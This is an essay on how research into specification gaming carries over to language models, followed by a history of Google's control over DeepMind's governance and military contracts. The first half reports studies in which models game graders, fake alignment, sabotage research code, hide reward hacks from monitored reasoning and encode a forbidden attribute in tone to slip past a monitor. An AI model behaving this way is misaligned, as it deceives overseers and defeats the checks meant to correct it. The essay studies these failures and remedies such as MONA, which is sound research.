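Machine-learning researchers already knew that a model can rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. A well-known pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than signs of the disease. On this view, the CoinRun agent has the same problem, and calling its habit a "goal" only makes it sound more threatening.

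Shah and colleagues accepted part of this. They described goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures and related it to existing research on misleading correlations, but singled it out because of the harm it could do. An agent that breaks down in a new situation usually achieves nothing, whereas one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do serious damage, as the agent with the misleading partner did on a small scale.

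*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives another reason, which is that a standard fix for poor generalization could make an agent's behavior worse. An agent might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If its predictions are poor, improving them makes it behave better. But if the scoring is biased, better predictions let it plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

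This is a sound argument about how the two failures could differ, but the small experiments don't support it. More varied training, the standard fix, worked in CoinRun and the monster world. In the Gopher case, the model had learned a pattern from ten examples with two unknowns each, and a sceptic could fairly call that pattern a habit. Shah and colleagues also said their concept can't predict which goal a model will learn, only that more than one is possible.

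So the objection is mostly right about the 2022 examples. The separate name would be justified if a wrong goal survived varied training, which Shah and colleagues feared could happen in a model that knew what its trainers wanted to see. In 2022, nobody had a good way to test for that in a large model.

### Language models in the old gridworlds

The most direct way to test whether the agent results carry over is to give the 2017 gridworlds to language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (reward hacking is now the more common name for specification gaming), Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and tested four models on them. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but didn't explain the task. The table gives the average visible and hidden scores of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, over 100 episodes.

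| World | Loophole or hazard | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | A short cut that is forbidden even when nobody is watching | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | A spot from which every tomato looks watered | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Sokoban | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Boat Race | Going back and forth over one tile | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Safe Interruptibility | A button that prevents a shutdown | −33.4 | −17.8 |

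In three worlds the visible score was higher than the hidden one, as it was for the 2017 agents. The results from the other two are harder to interpret. In Boat Race, the agent earns points by stepping onto arrow tiles around a circuit. GPT-5-mini ended up going back and forth between two cells, but it scored only about 9 of roughly 50 available points, so it wasn't exploiting the reward very well. In the shutdown world, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best hidden score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it. Some of these results come from confusion and others from gaming, and the scores alone don't distinguish them.

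Çağatan and Zhao anticipated part of this problem and told another Qwen model to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which shows that much of the earlier failure came from not knowing the task. That was still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without the instruction.

They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on these worlds. The visible score rose, but the hidden score did not, and sometimes fell. The 2017 agents had failed in the same way, but part of the reason was new. Unlike those agents, which started out knowing nothing, these models already played tolerably well, so they settled on the first rewarding strategy they found and never discovered the safe one. Larger models, changes to the prompt and a bonus for varied behaviour did not solve this.

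### More training by reward, more gaming

By 2025 AI companies were training language models heavily with RL on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answer. If the agent researchers were right, those models should game their tasks more than they did before that training.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested this directly in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Lindner, who had worked on the Alignment Team's threat models, advised the project from Google DeepMind. In each of the paper's eight tasks, a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a salesperson must meet a quota that can be reached only by recording invalid sales. In another, a programmer must pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. In a third, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, including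 one that recommends replacing the assistant.

They compared four models with versions of the same models that had received further training, including RL. The further-trained version gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. A 170% rise would take a rate of 10% to 27%. The average rise was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, which is consistent with the large amount of code in the training. Telling a model not to exploit a particular loophole, or giving it a way to give up honestly, reduced the gaming substantially but did not stop it.

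The researchers acknowledged that some of the earlier models in these comparisons could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase in cheating comes from greater skill. That still fits Krakovna and colleagues' prediction about stronger learners.

Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a pretrained model some knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on a selection of Anthropic's real coding environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. Unexpectedly, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned and tried to sabotage the code of the research project itself. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A system that behaves well in the kind of situation its safety training covered and badly elsewhere is close to what Shah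 and colleagues had described.

### Models that follow the grader

All these results show models exploiting loopholes, but they don't show what goals the models are pursuing. That matters for the objection about generalization, because a model might have learned a collection of coding tricks or a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell apart goals that coincide in training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their opening example is the agent that ran right instead of collecting the coin. Like that agent's two possible goals, "do what the developer intends" and "do what the grader rewards" coincide in training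 whenever the grader is correct. They lead to different behavior only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developer intends.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of it, each on different invented documents resembling ordinary training text. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming task, which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. Because the copies differ only in their beliefs, the difference in their behaviour measures how far beliefs about the grader control it.

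They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose the answer the testers seem to want, as some models did.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run, without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
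|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding tests, the late versions also sided with the grader more often than the early ones did, even on choices as trivial as which kind of quotation mark to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the model's preference between them changed little during the run. So reinforcement learning had mostly increased the model's sensitivity to the grader.

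This is the best evidence so far that the lesson of CoinRun carries over to large models. It is also a stronger reply to sceptics than the 2022 examples, because the usual remedy of varying the training tasks may not work. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels taught the agent that the coin mattered. But a model that pursues reward and correctly guesses what the grader wants earns full marks on every task, so there is no equivalent level and training has nothing to correct.

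Varied training might encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking that starts out rare can still become dominant if the training is diverse enough.

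A simplified count shows why. Suppose a run has 10,000 practice attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind gets up to 1,000 chances to be reinforced, while the strategy of working out what the grader wants gets up to 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, the trick gets at most 10 chances and the general strategy still gets up to 10,000. Honestly trying to do what the developer intends also works on every task, so variety alone doesn't favour either of these two general strategies.

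### Reasons for doubt

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this type of RL, and found no effect. Olmo also showed the smallest increase in gaming, 32%, in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the earlier model in that pair had already learned from the written reasoning of RL-trained models. Olmo may have had too little RL to show the effect, or the effect may come from something particular to o3's training. A single replication by a course participant isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

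Ordinary cheating may also come from a habit of bluffing, which doesn't require a model to think about a grader. *why do models task game*, an analysis centred on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, reports that the models that cheat most on long tasks also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. The analysis acknowledges that this correlation is weak evidence, and a third factor could produce both habits. But it is a reason not to treat every gamed test as evidence of reward-seeking.

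### Google's accidental experiment

In Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Gemini 4 Argon, a DeepMind model, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a mistake in a small training run that did not feed into any product. Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model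 kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

DeepMind's agent researchers had seen something very similar in 2020, when they turned a tampering detector into a penalty and the agent learned to move its blocks in ways that the detector missed. In both cases, training against a warning sign mostly removed the sign. On this point the 2020 result carried over to language models, though it would have been reasonable to doubt that at the time, since the experiment used apples and blocks.

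### MONA

DeepMind also carried remedies over from agent research to language models, most clearly in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Its authors, at Google DeepMind, included Shah, Varma and Lindner.

Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In the single-step kind, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In the multi-step kind, at least two steps have to work together, and none would be enough alone. For example, a model may be rewarded when its program passes tests that it wrote itself beforehand. It can write tests that are correct but far too easy, so that a judge checking them one at a time finds nothing wrong, and then pass them all with bad code.

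Ordinary RL teaches this because it gives the earlier step credit for what happens later. Let $r_i$ be the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ the factor that shrinks later rewards. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action at step $i$ that maximises

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

A MONA agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. Learning is short-sighted, and any long view comes from the overseer.

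Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, and the code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Without discounting, ordinary RL gives writing easy tests a total reward of 1.9 and writing thorough tests 1.5, so the model learns to write easy ones. MONA gives both 0.9, so training doesn't favor the easy ones. If the overseer also values thoroughness, the thorough tests earn more.

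The researchers tried this in three settings, two of which used a Gemini language model:

- **Writing tests, then code.** The model trained by ordinary RL wrote easy tests and scored well on them, but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the researchers' tests.
- **Loan decisions.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary RL taught the model to hide it in the tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's as needing "careful consideration". The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
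- **A gridworld with a camera.** An agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees it happen. The ordinary agent pushed one box in front of the camera and scored with both. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole and stopped.

The loan case comes closest to the old worry about deceiving a judge. It arose in a standard training set-up, and no one had suggested a code to the model.

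MONA combines two lines of DeepMind's earlier work, decoupled approval and process-based feedback. Decoupled approval used an overseer's far-sighted judgement in place of later rewards, and *MONA* describes it as a similar method that depends on stronger assumptions. Process-based feedback rewarded steps as well as answers. In the MONA experiments, ordinary RL agents received the same reward for each step as the MONA agents but still cheated, so rewarding steps was not enough while the steps also got credit for the outcome. The researchers used causal diagrams from the agent work to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its present situation and reward, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence all later situations and rewards.

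The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's result as the approval, the model learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating came back.

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. A model could still write code that checks for the expected inputs and prints the expected answers. The method also gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, for example, would have been hard or impossible to learn this way. Shah and his co-authors did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but they thought developers would need it when models became too capable for people to judge their plans.

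### What carried over

Language models exploit loopholes in their objectives, as small agents do. Evidence from four pairs of models and from o3 suggests that training with rewards makes this worse, as the agent researchers expected. Some remedies for small agents also apply to language models, including replacing later rewards with approval and not training against a detector.

The environments did not carry over as well to language models. Researchers had to convert the gridworlds to text, and a language model can look dangerous or safe only because it misread the grid. REALab's blocks could show that an agent would corrupt its feedback, but the promise-breaking and the hidden nationality depended on language, as Irving's team had expected of the most important failures. The gridworld in *MONA* was still useful because it let the researchers study long plans that were impractical to study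 with a language model.

The published algorithms did not carry over unchanged either. *MONA* kept the overseer's approval from the 2020 work but not the decoupling. Pretraining also changes what RL does. A small agent starts with random moves, whereas Gemini was already so skilled that the *MONA* researchers had to tell it to be a bad programmer to leave RL something to improve. Gemini also tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the model kept hiding it.

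An experiment could test whether small agents are a good guide to these failures or whether language models need their own science. Researchers would start two RL runs from the same pretrained model, with equal compute and carefully checked graders. One run would use a few kinds of task and the other would use thousands. They would apply Højmark and colleagues' method before, during and after both runs.

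If sensitivity to the grader grew in the narrow run and stayed low in the varied one, both the failure and its cure would have carried over from small agents to the language model, and the sceptic could call the failure ordinary poor generalization. If sensitivity grew more in the varied run, as van der Weij and colleagues' framework suggests it may, the failure would have carried over without the cure. If the model was already sensitive before any reward, and neither run changed that, then it had learned to please graders from text, which an agent trained from scratch in a gridworld could not have shown.

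## What difference Google's ownership made

Google owned DeepMind throughout 2020–2022 and could have pushed the lab towards or away from language models, but no public evidence shows that it did. Ownership mattered more because it gave Google the final decision whenever the lab's safety and ethics researchers thought a project was wrong, an arrangement DeepMind's founders spent years trying to change.

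### The promises that came with the sale

Google paid more than $500 million for DeepMind in 2014, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). The founders also asked for safeguards. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay about his 2026 resignation, Turner writes that Google promised nobody would use the lab's AI for weapons or other military purposes. Google also promised an ethics board.

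A stronger safeguard became public in 2019. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarised an article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. The article's anonymous source described a contract, called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

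A safety board met only once, in 2015. According to *The Infinity Machine*, it met at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and those present included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans and later that year backed a new rival, OpenAI. Hassabis regarded this as a betrayal. It is unclear whether this was the board in the contract or the secretive one that Suleyman was still describing in 2017.

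If the contract was as solid as the source believed, the founders probably kept negotiating because it covered only AGI. Google would still control everything short of that, including any language model it might sell to an army, and the board's powers would not apply until someone ruled that a system had become AGI.

### The autonomy talks

The founders therefore asked for DeepMind to be semi-independent. In the version Mallaby describes, its board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed two of the outside members to outvote the other.

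According to Singh, the options that DeepMind's leaders proposed included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that it had bought the lab and was still paying for it. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019 alone, more than the $500 million usually given as the lowest estimate of its purchase price.

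Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board, announced in December 2019 that he was leaving for a policy job at Google. DeepMind's talks with Google continued without him for more than a year. In late April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks had ended, and Parmy Olson reported this in *The Wall Street Journal* the following month.

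Hassabis also told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article from the same month, identifies the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. According to Fudzilla, Suleyman already sat on it, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join. DeepMind was therefore represented on the council, but outsiders no longer had the deciding say.

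| Arrangement | Who would decide | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety board, 2015 | Insiders and invited outsiders, including Musk | It met once |
| Ethics and Safety Review Agreement | An ethics board with unnamed members, for AGI only | Its status after 2021 is unclear |
| Semi-independent DeepMind | Three insiders, three from Alphabet, three outsiders | Google refused |
| Advanced Technology Review Council | Mostly senior Google executives | It took over review in 2021; its decisions are not public |

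A DeepMind spokesperson said in response to the news that the lab still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. That was probably true of daily research, since the teams kept choosing their own projects, but the founders had wanted the power to refuse their owner.

### The case that insiders cannot bind a company

An employee can argue against a project or resign over it, but can't forbid it. Managers choose the reviewers, decide whether to act on their advice, and can move them to another department next year. The company can also rewrite any promise it has made only to itself. A promise limits a company when somebody else can enforce it, such as a regulator or a board the company can't dismiss.

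This doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The law requires large companies to hire outside auditors, however honest their own accountants are, because people are badly placed to report wrongdoing by the firm that pays their salary. The same applies to a senior person who stays at a company to influence its decisions. Turner argues that such a person faces the same pressure as a governance board would, but in private, and with shares in the company, friends among its managers and a self-image tied to its success.

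In December 2020, while DeepMind's negotiators were still hoping for a deal with Google, critics could point to Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru as an example. Four months later, DeepMind's researchers learned that Google executives would review their work.

### The case for leaning in

Hassabis drew a different lesson from the failed talks. He told Mallaby that he had wanted a "trustless" arrangement, in which safety would not depend on anybody's good intentions, but had come to think this was unrealistic. He thought a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and a charter written years ahead would probably set the wrong limits. So he decided to try "leaning into Google rather than leaning out", because a colleague who shares in the company's successes is included in the discussion when a safety question comes up.

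There are reasons for this view besides resignation to defeat. DeepMind's 2015 board included outsiders who later backed a competitor. OpenAI had the kind of non-profit control that DeepMind's founders wanted, but when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days. A charter from 2015 would also have been written by people thinking about game-playing agents, and it might have left out chatbots.

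The insider can also step in earlier. A review board usually sees a finished proposal and can approve it or send it back. Someone who works with the engineers can suggest a different reward or an extra test while the change is still easy to make, and nobody has to lose a public argument.

Turner points out that Hassabis adopted this view only after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused him the alternative. That is a reason to be suspicious of the view, but it doesn't make the arguments for it wrong.

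The two positions are also closer than they look. Hassabis claims influence but not a veto, and his critics mostly deny that this influence lasts when Google's interests seriously conflict with its researchers'. The public record for 2020–22 does little to settle the matter because it consists mostly of cases in which both wanted the same thing.

### Computing power

The clearest benefit of Google's ownership was computing power. DeepMind trained Gopher on Google's own TPUv3 chips. According to *Scaling Language Models*, the model's parameters and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each of them took up 2.5 tebibytes. Each core of a chip had 16 gibibytes of memory, so storage alone required at least 160 cores. The training run used more than one "pod" of 1,024 chips.

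Irving's team relied on this because it wanted to test supervision on the strongest models available. A university group with the same ideas could not have made GopherCite. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes a rich parent company as the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic still lack, and credits Hassabis with seeing the importance of having one when he sold the lab.

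A lab did not need to be owned by a large technology company to get computers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with Microsoft as an investor, not an owner. Being owned by Google also doesn't guarantee DeepMind enough chips, because Google decides where they go. Google now sells its chips to Anthropic, and DeepMind researchers complain that they can't get enough of them, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*.

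None of this shows whether taking part in Google's decisions is an effective way to influence them. DeepMind got Google's chips through the sale, as its founders had intended, and began work on Gopher before Hassabis gave up on the talks in 2021. The chips and Gopher are good evidence for his decision to sell in 2014, but little evidence for or against his decision to give up on the talks.

### Agents, language models and the owner

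DeepMind was already working on language models, which have obvious uses for a search company, when the talks ended in April 2021, so the new review arrangement can't have caused that work. DeepMind had assembled MassiveText, the collection of text on which it trained Gopher, by November 2020. The ethics researchers had started their study of language models that autumn.

Google was pressing DeepMind to make money in those years, but the known results were longer battery life on Android phones and lower energy costs in data centres, neither of which needed a chatbot. Google also had strong language research groups of its own, which could have made it want more language work from DeepMind or made DeepMind's help seem unnecessary. Both are plausible, but no published document supports either.

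The researchers' explanations don't mention instructions from Google. Irving talked about supervision, and Shah about GPT-3. The omission is only weak evidence that Google gave no instructions, because people rarely say publicly that their company's owner told them what to study. But the reasons they gave are enough to account for what they did.

Google's ownership more likely had an indirect effect. Google covered DeepMind's losses, so the lab could spend years on agents that played games without having to sell anything. Google's money later paid for the language model Gopher as well. There is no sign that ownership determined how DeepMind chose between the two kinds of work, or how it divided work between the Alignment Team and the Scalable Alignment Team.

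### Gopher stayed in the laboratory

DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021 but did not release it. Kahn took the announcement as a signal that the lab meant to play a larger part in language research. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, but DeepMind did not do the same with Gopher. It did not release Sparrow in 2022 either.

Safety researchers had reason to be cautious. In the Gopher paper, Rae and his colleagues found that their larger models were more likely than smaller ones to respond toxically to toxic prompts, but also better at recognising toxic text. A supporter of Hassabis's view could say that people worried about such results were close enough to the release decision to keep the model in-house.

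Google also had business reasons to want Gopher held back. A chatbot that invented facts could embarrass a company people trust for accurate information, and one that answered questions well could take traffic from its search engine. DeepMind had less reason to release the model because it was a research lab with no language product to sell. Nobody has published an account of who decided to hold Gopher back or whether the review council discussed it.

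Later events favour the sceptics. Once the public had taken to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Google declared a "code red", and Hassabis told Mallaby a few months later that this was wartime. If the researchers' caution alone had held Gopher back, it should still have had some influence after ChatGPT. It may have shaped tests and filters that outsiders couldn't see, but the policy of keeping chatbots in the laboratory ended once there was no longer a commercial argument for it.

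### Critical papers and Google's other groups

DeepMind's researchers could still publish criticism of language models after Timnit Gebru's exit from Google, as their 2021 catalogue of 21 risks shows. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) both announced Gopher and described its ethical problems. Rae, Irving and Weidinger came from the model-building, safety and ethics groups respectively. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu co-authored the paper that reported Gopher's toxicity results.

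That freedom was real, but it carried little commercial risk for the company. Gopher had no customers, so an unflattering finding about it could not hurt sales, whereas Gebru's paper concerned a technology that Google was already using. Nobody can tell from 2020–22 whether DeepMind's researchers were freer than Google's, because DeepMind had almost no language products to criticise.

There is even less evidence of links with Google's own language and ethics groups. *The Wall Street Journal*'s report mentioned Google's plan to enlarge its AI ethics team, but that is not evidence of joint work with DeepMind. Google's language models of the period, such as LaMDA and PaLM, came from other parts of the company.

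DeepMind's separation from Google probably kept its ethics researchers at a distance from the dispute over Timnit Gebru and gave them little say over the models Google was preparing for the public. That lack of influence was a reason for anyone who wanted safe products to accept closer ties with Google.

### The merger and the weapons pledge

Google ended DeepMind's separation from the rest of the company in April 2023 by merging it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. Hassabis had lost the argument about independence, but as head of the combined Google DeepMind he gained control of far more of Google's AI.

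The safety researchers now worked in the organisation that built Google's main model, Gemini. They could test remedies such as MONA on it, and the ethics researchers gained influence over how it talks to people. Closer involvement with Google was meant to achieve this. But their place in the company depended on its managers, who decided in 2026 to move a responsibility team out of the lab.

The founders' original wishes conflicted most clearly with their owner's plans over weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. That year DeepMind, as an organisation, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

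Google removed the two prohibitions from its principles in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, and that companies needed to work with governments. He thought nothing essential had changed, because the principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms.

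His argument has some force, since a line drawn in 2018 may look wrong after several years of war in Europe, as he had said of rules written in advance. But Turner's answer is better. A commitment is meant to hold even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, and a rule that tells a company to weigh the two each time commits it to nothing in particular. Google could have redrawn the line, for instance by allowing missile defence while still ruling out weapons that choose human targets by themselves. Instead it deleted the line, and nobody outside the company had the standing to object.

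### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). The contract states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it also denies Google any right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called such restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

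Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's safety team, had tried to use the kind of access that Hassabis recommends. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, signed by about 250 colleagues, and had lunch with Dean. He also wrote a 25-page proposal that would require a person to control each use of force and bar the AI from profiling people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member review body would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule it, but this would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to the AI staff.

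He sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who passed him to their subordinates, and they told him to expect no answer for months. Google signed before the end of April, although managers had assured him it wouldn't. He resigned in June.

Turner tells one side and leaves out private conversations, so readers can't know what Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai. He admits that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. Still, the company's interests plainly conflicted with the researchers' wishes in this case, and the researchers got only a non-binding sentence.

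Being independent wouldn't have guaranteed DeepMind a better result. OpenAI, which has no owner like Google, signed a similar deal. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. Still, an independent lab can choose whether to refuse a contract, which a subsidiary can't do if its parent wants the contract.

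One incident from the same spring supports Hassabis. On 11 February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after the Pentagon had accepted its entry. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google told the Pentagon that it lacked resources. The review seems to have ended Google's part in the project, and the company hid the reason. Other successes may be hidden in the same way, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence against in-house influence than it seems.

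### How long a seat lasts

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its separation from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

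Hassabis may have more time for safety as chairman, and his note to staff suggested he wanted it. But he built his influence through years of personal trust, and he can't pass that on to a successor as he could have passed on three board seats. Turner's proposal had a milder form of the same weakness. It relied on the chief scientist to appoint the review body, and Dean left Google the day Hassabis changed jobs.

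Some employees have since sought power that doesn't depend on managers' goodwill. On 12 November, two unions applied to a British government body for a ballot on recognition (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). About 1,000 staff would qualify, and the law would require the company to respect the result. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on using AI to route electricity, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

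According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis has also called for a standards body within the American government to oversee the companies that build the most advanced models, similar to the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. This is in tension with his remark to Mallaby that "safety isn't about governance structures". The proposal makes sense if he thinks a company can't be relied on to restrain itself while its competitors race ahead, but his critics say something similar about Google.

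### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the review council's records since 2021 of what DeepMind proposed, what the council delayed, changed or stopped, and who had asked for the change. A count of delays wouldn't be enough. If the council had delayed 20 projects out of 200, and 18 of the delays were over cost or legal risk, at most two could be due to the safety and ethics staff. The best evidence of their influence would be cases where a product team had good business reasons to go ahead but the council upheld a safety objection.

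The file on Gopher would show whether anybody proposed a release and who opposed it. Records of papers that managers held back would similarly show who limited the freedom to publish. Minutes from before and after April 2021 would help separate the effect of the new council from that of ChatGPT.

The quickest way to test whether Hassabis's influence made a difference would be to compare successive drafts of the Pentagon contract. If the first draft already contained the sentence about human oversight, his influence had no visible effect. If he added it, his influence produced one sentence, which the Pentagon is free to ignore.
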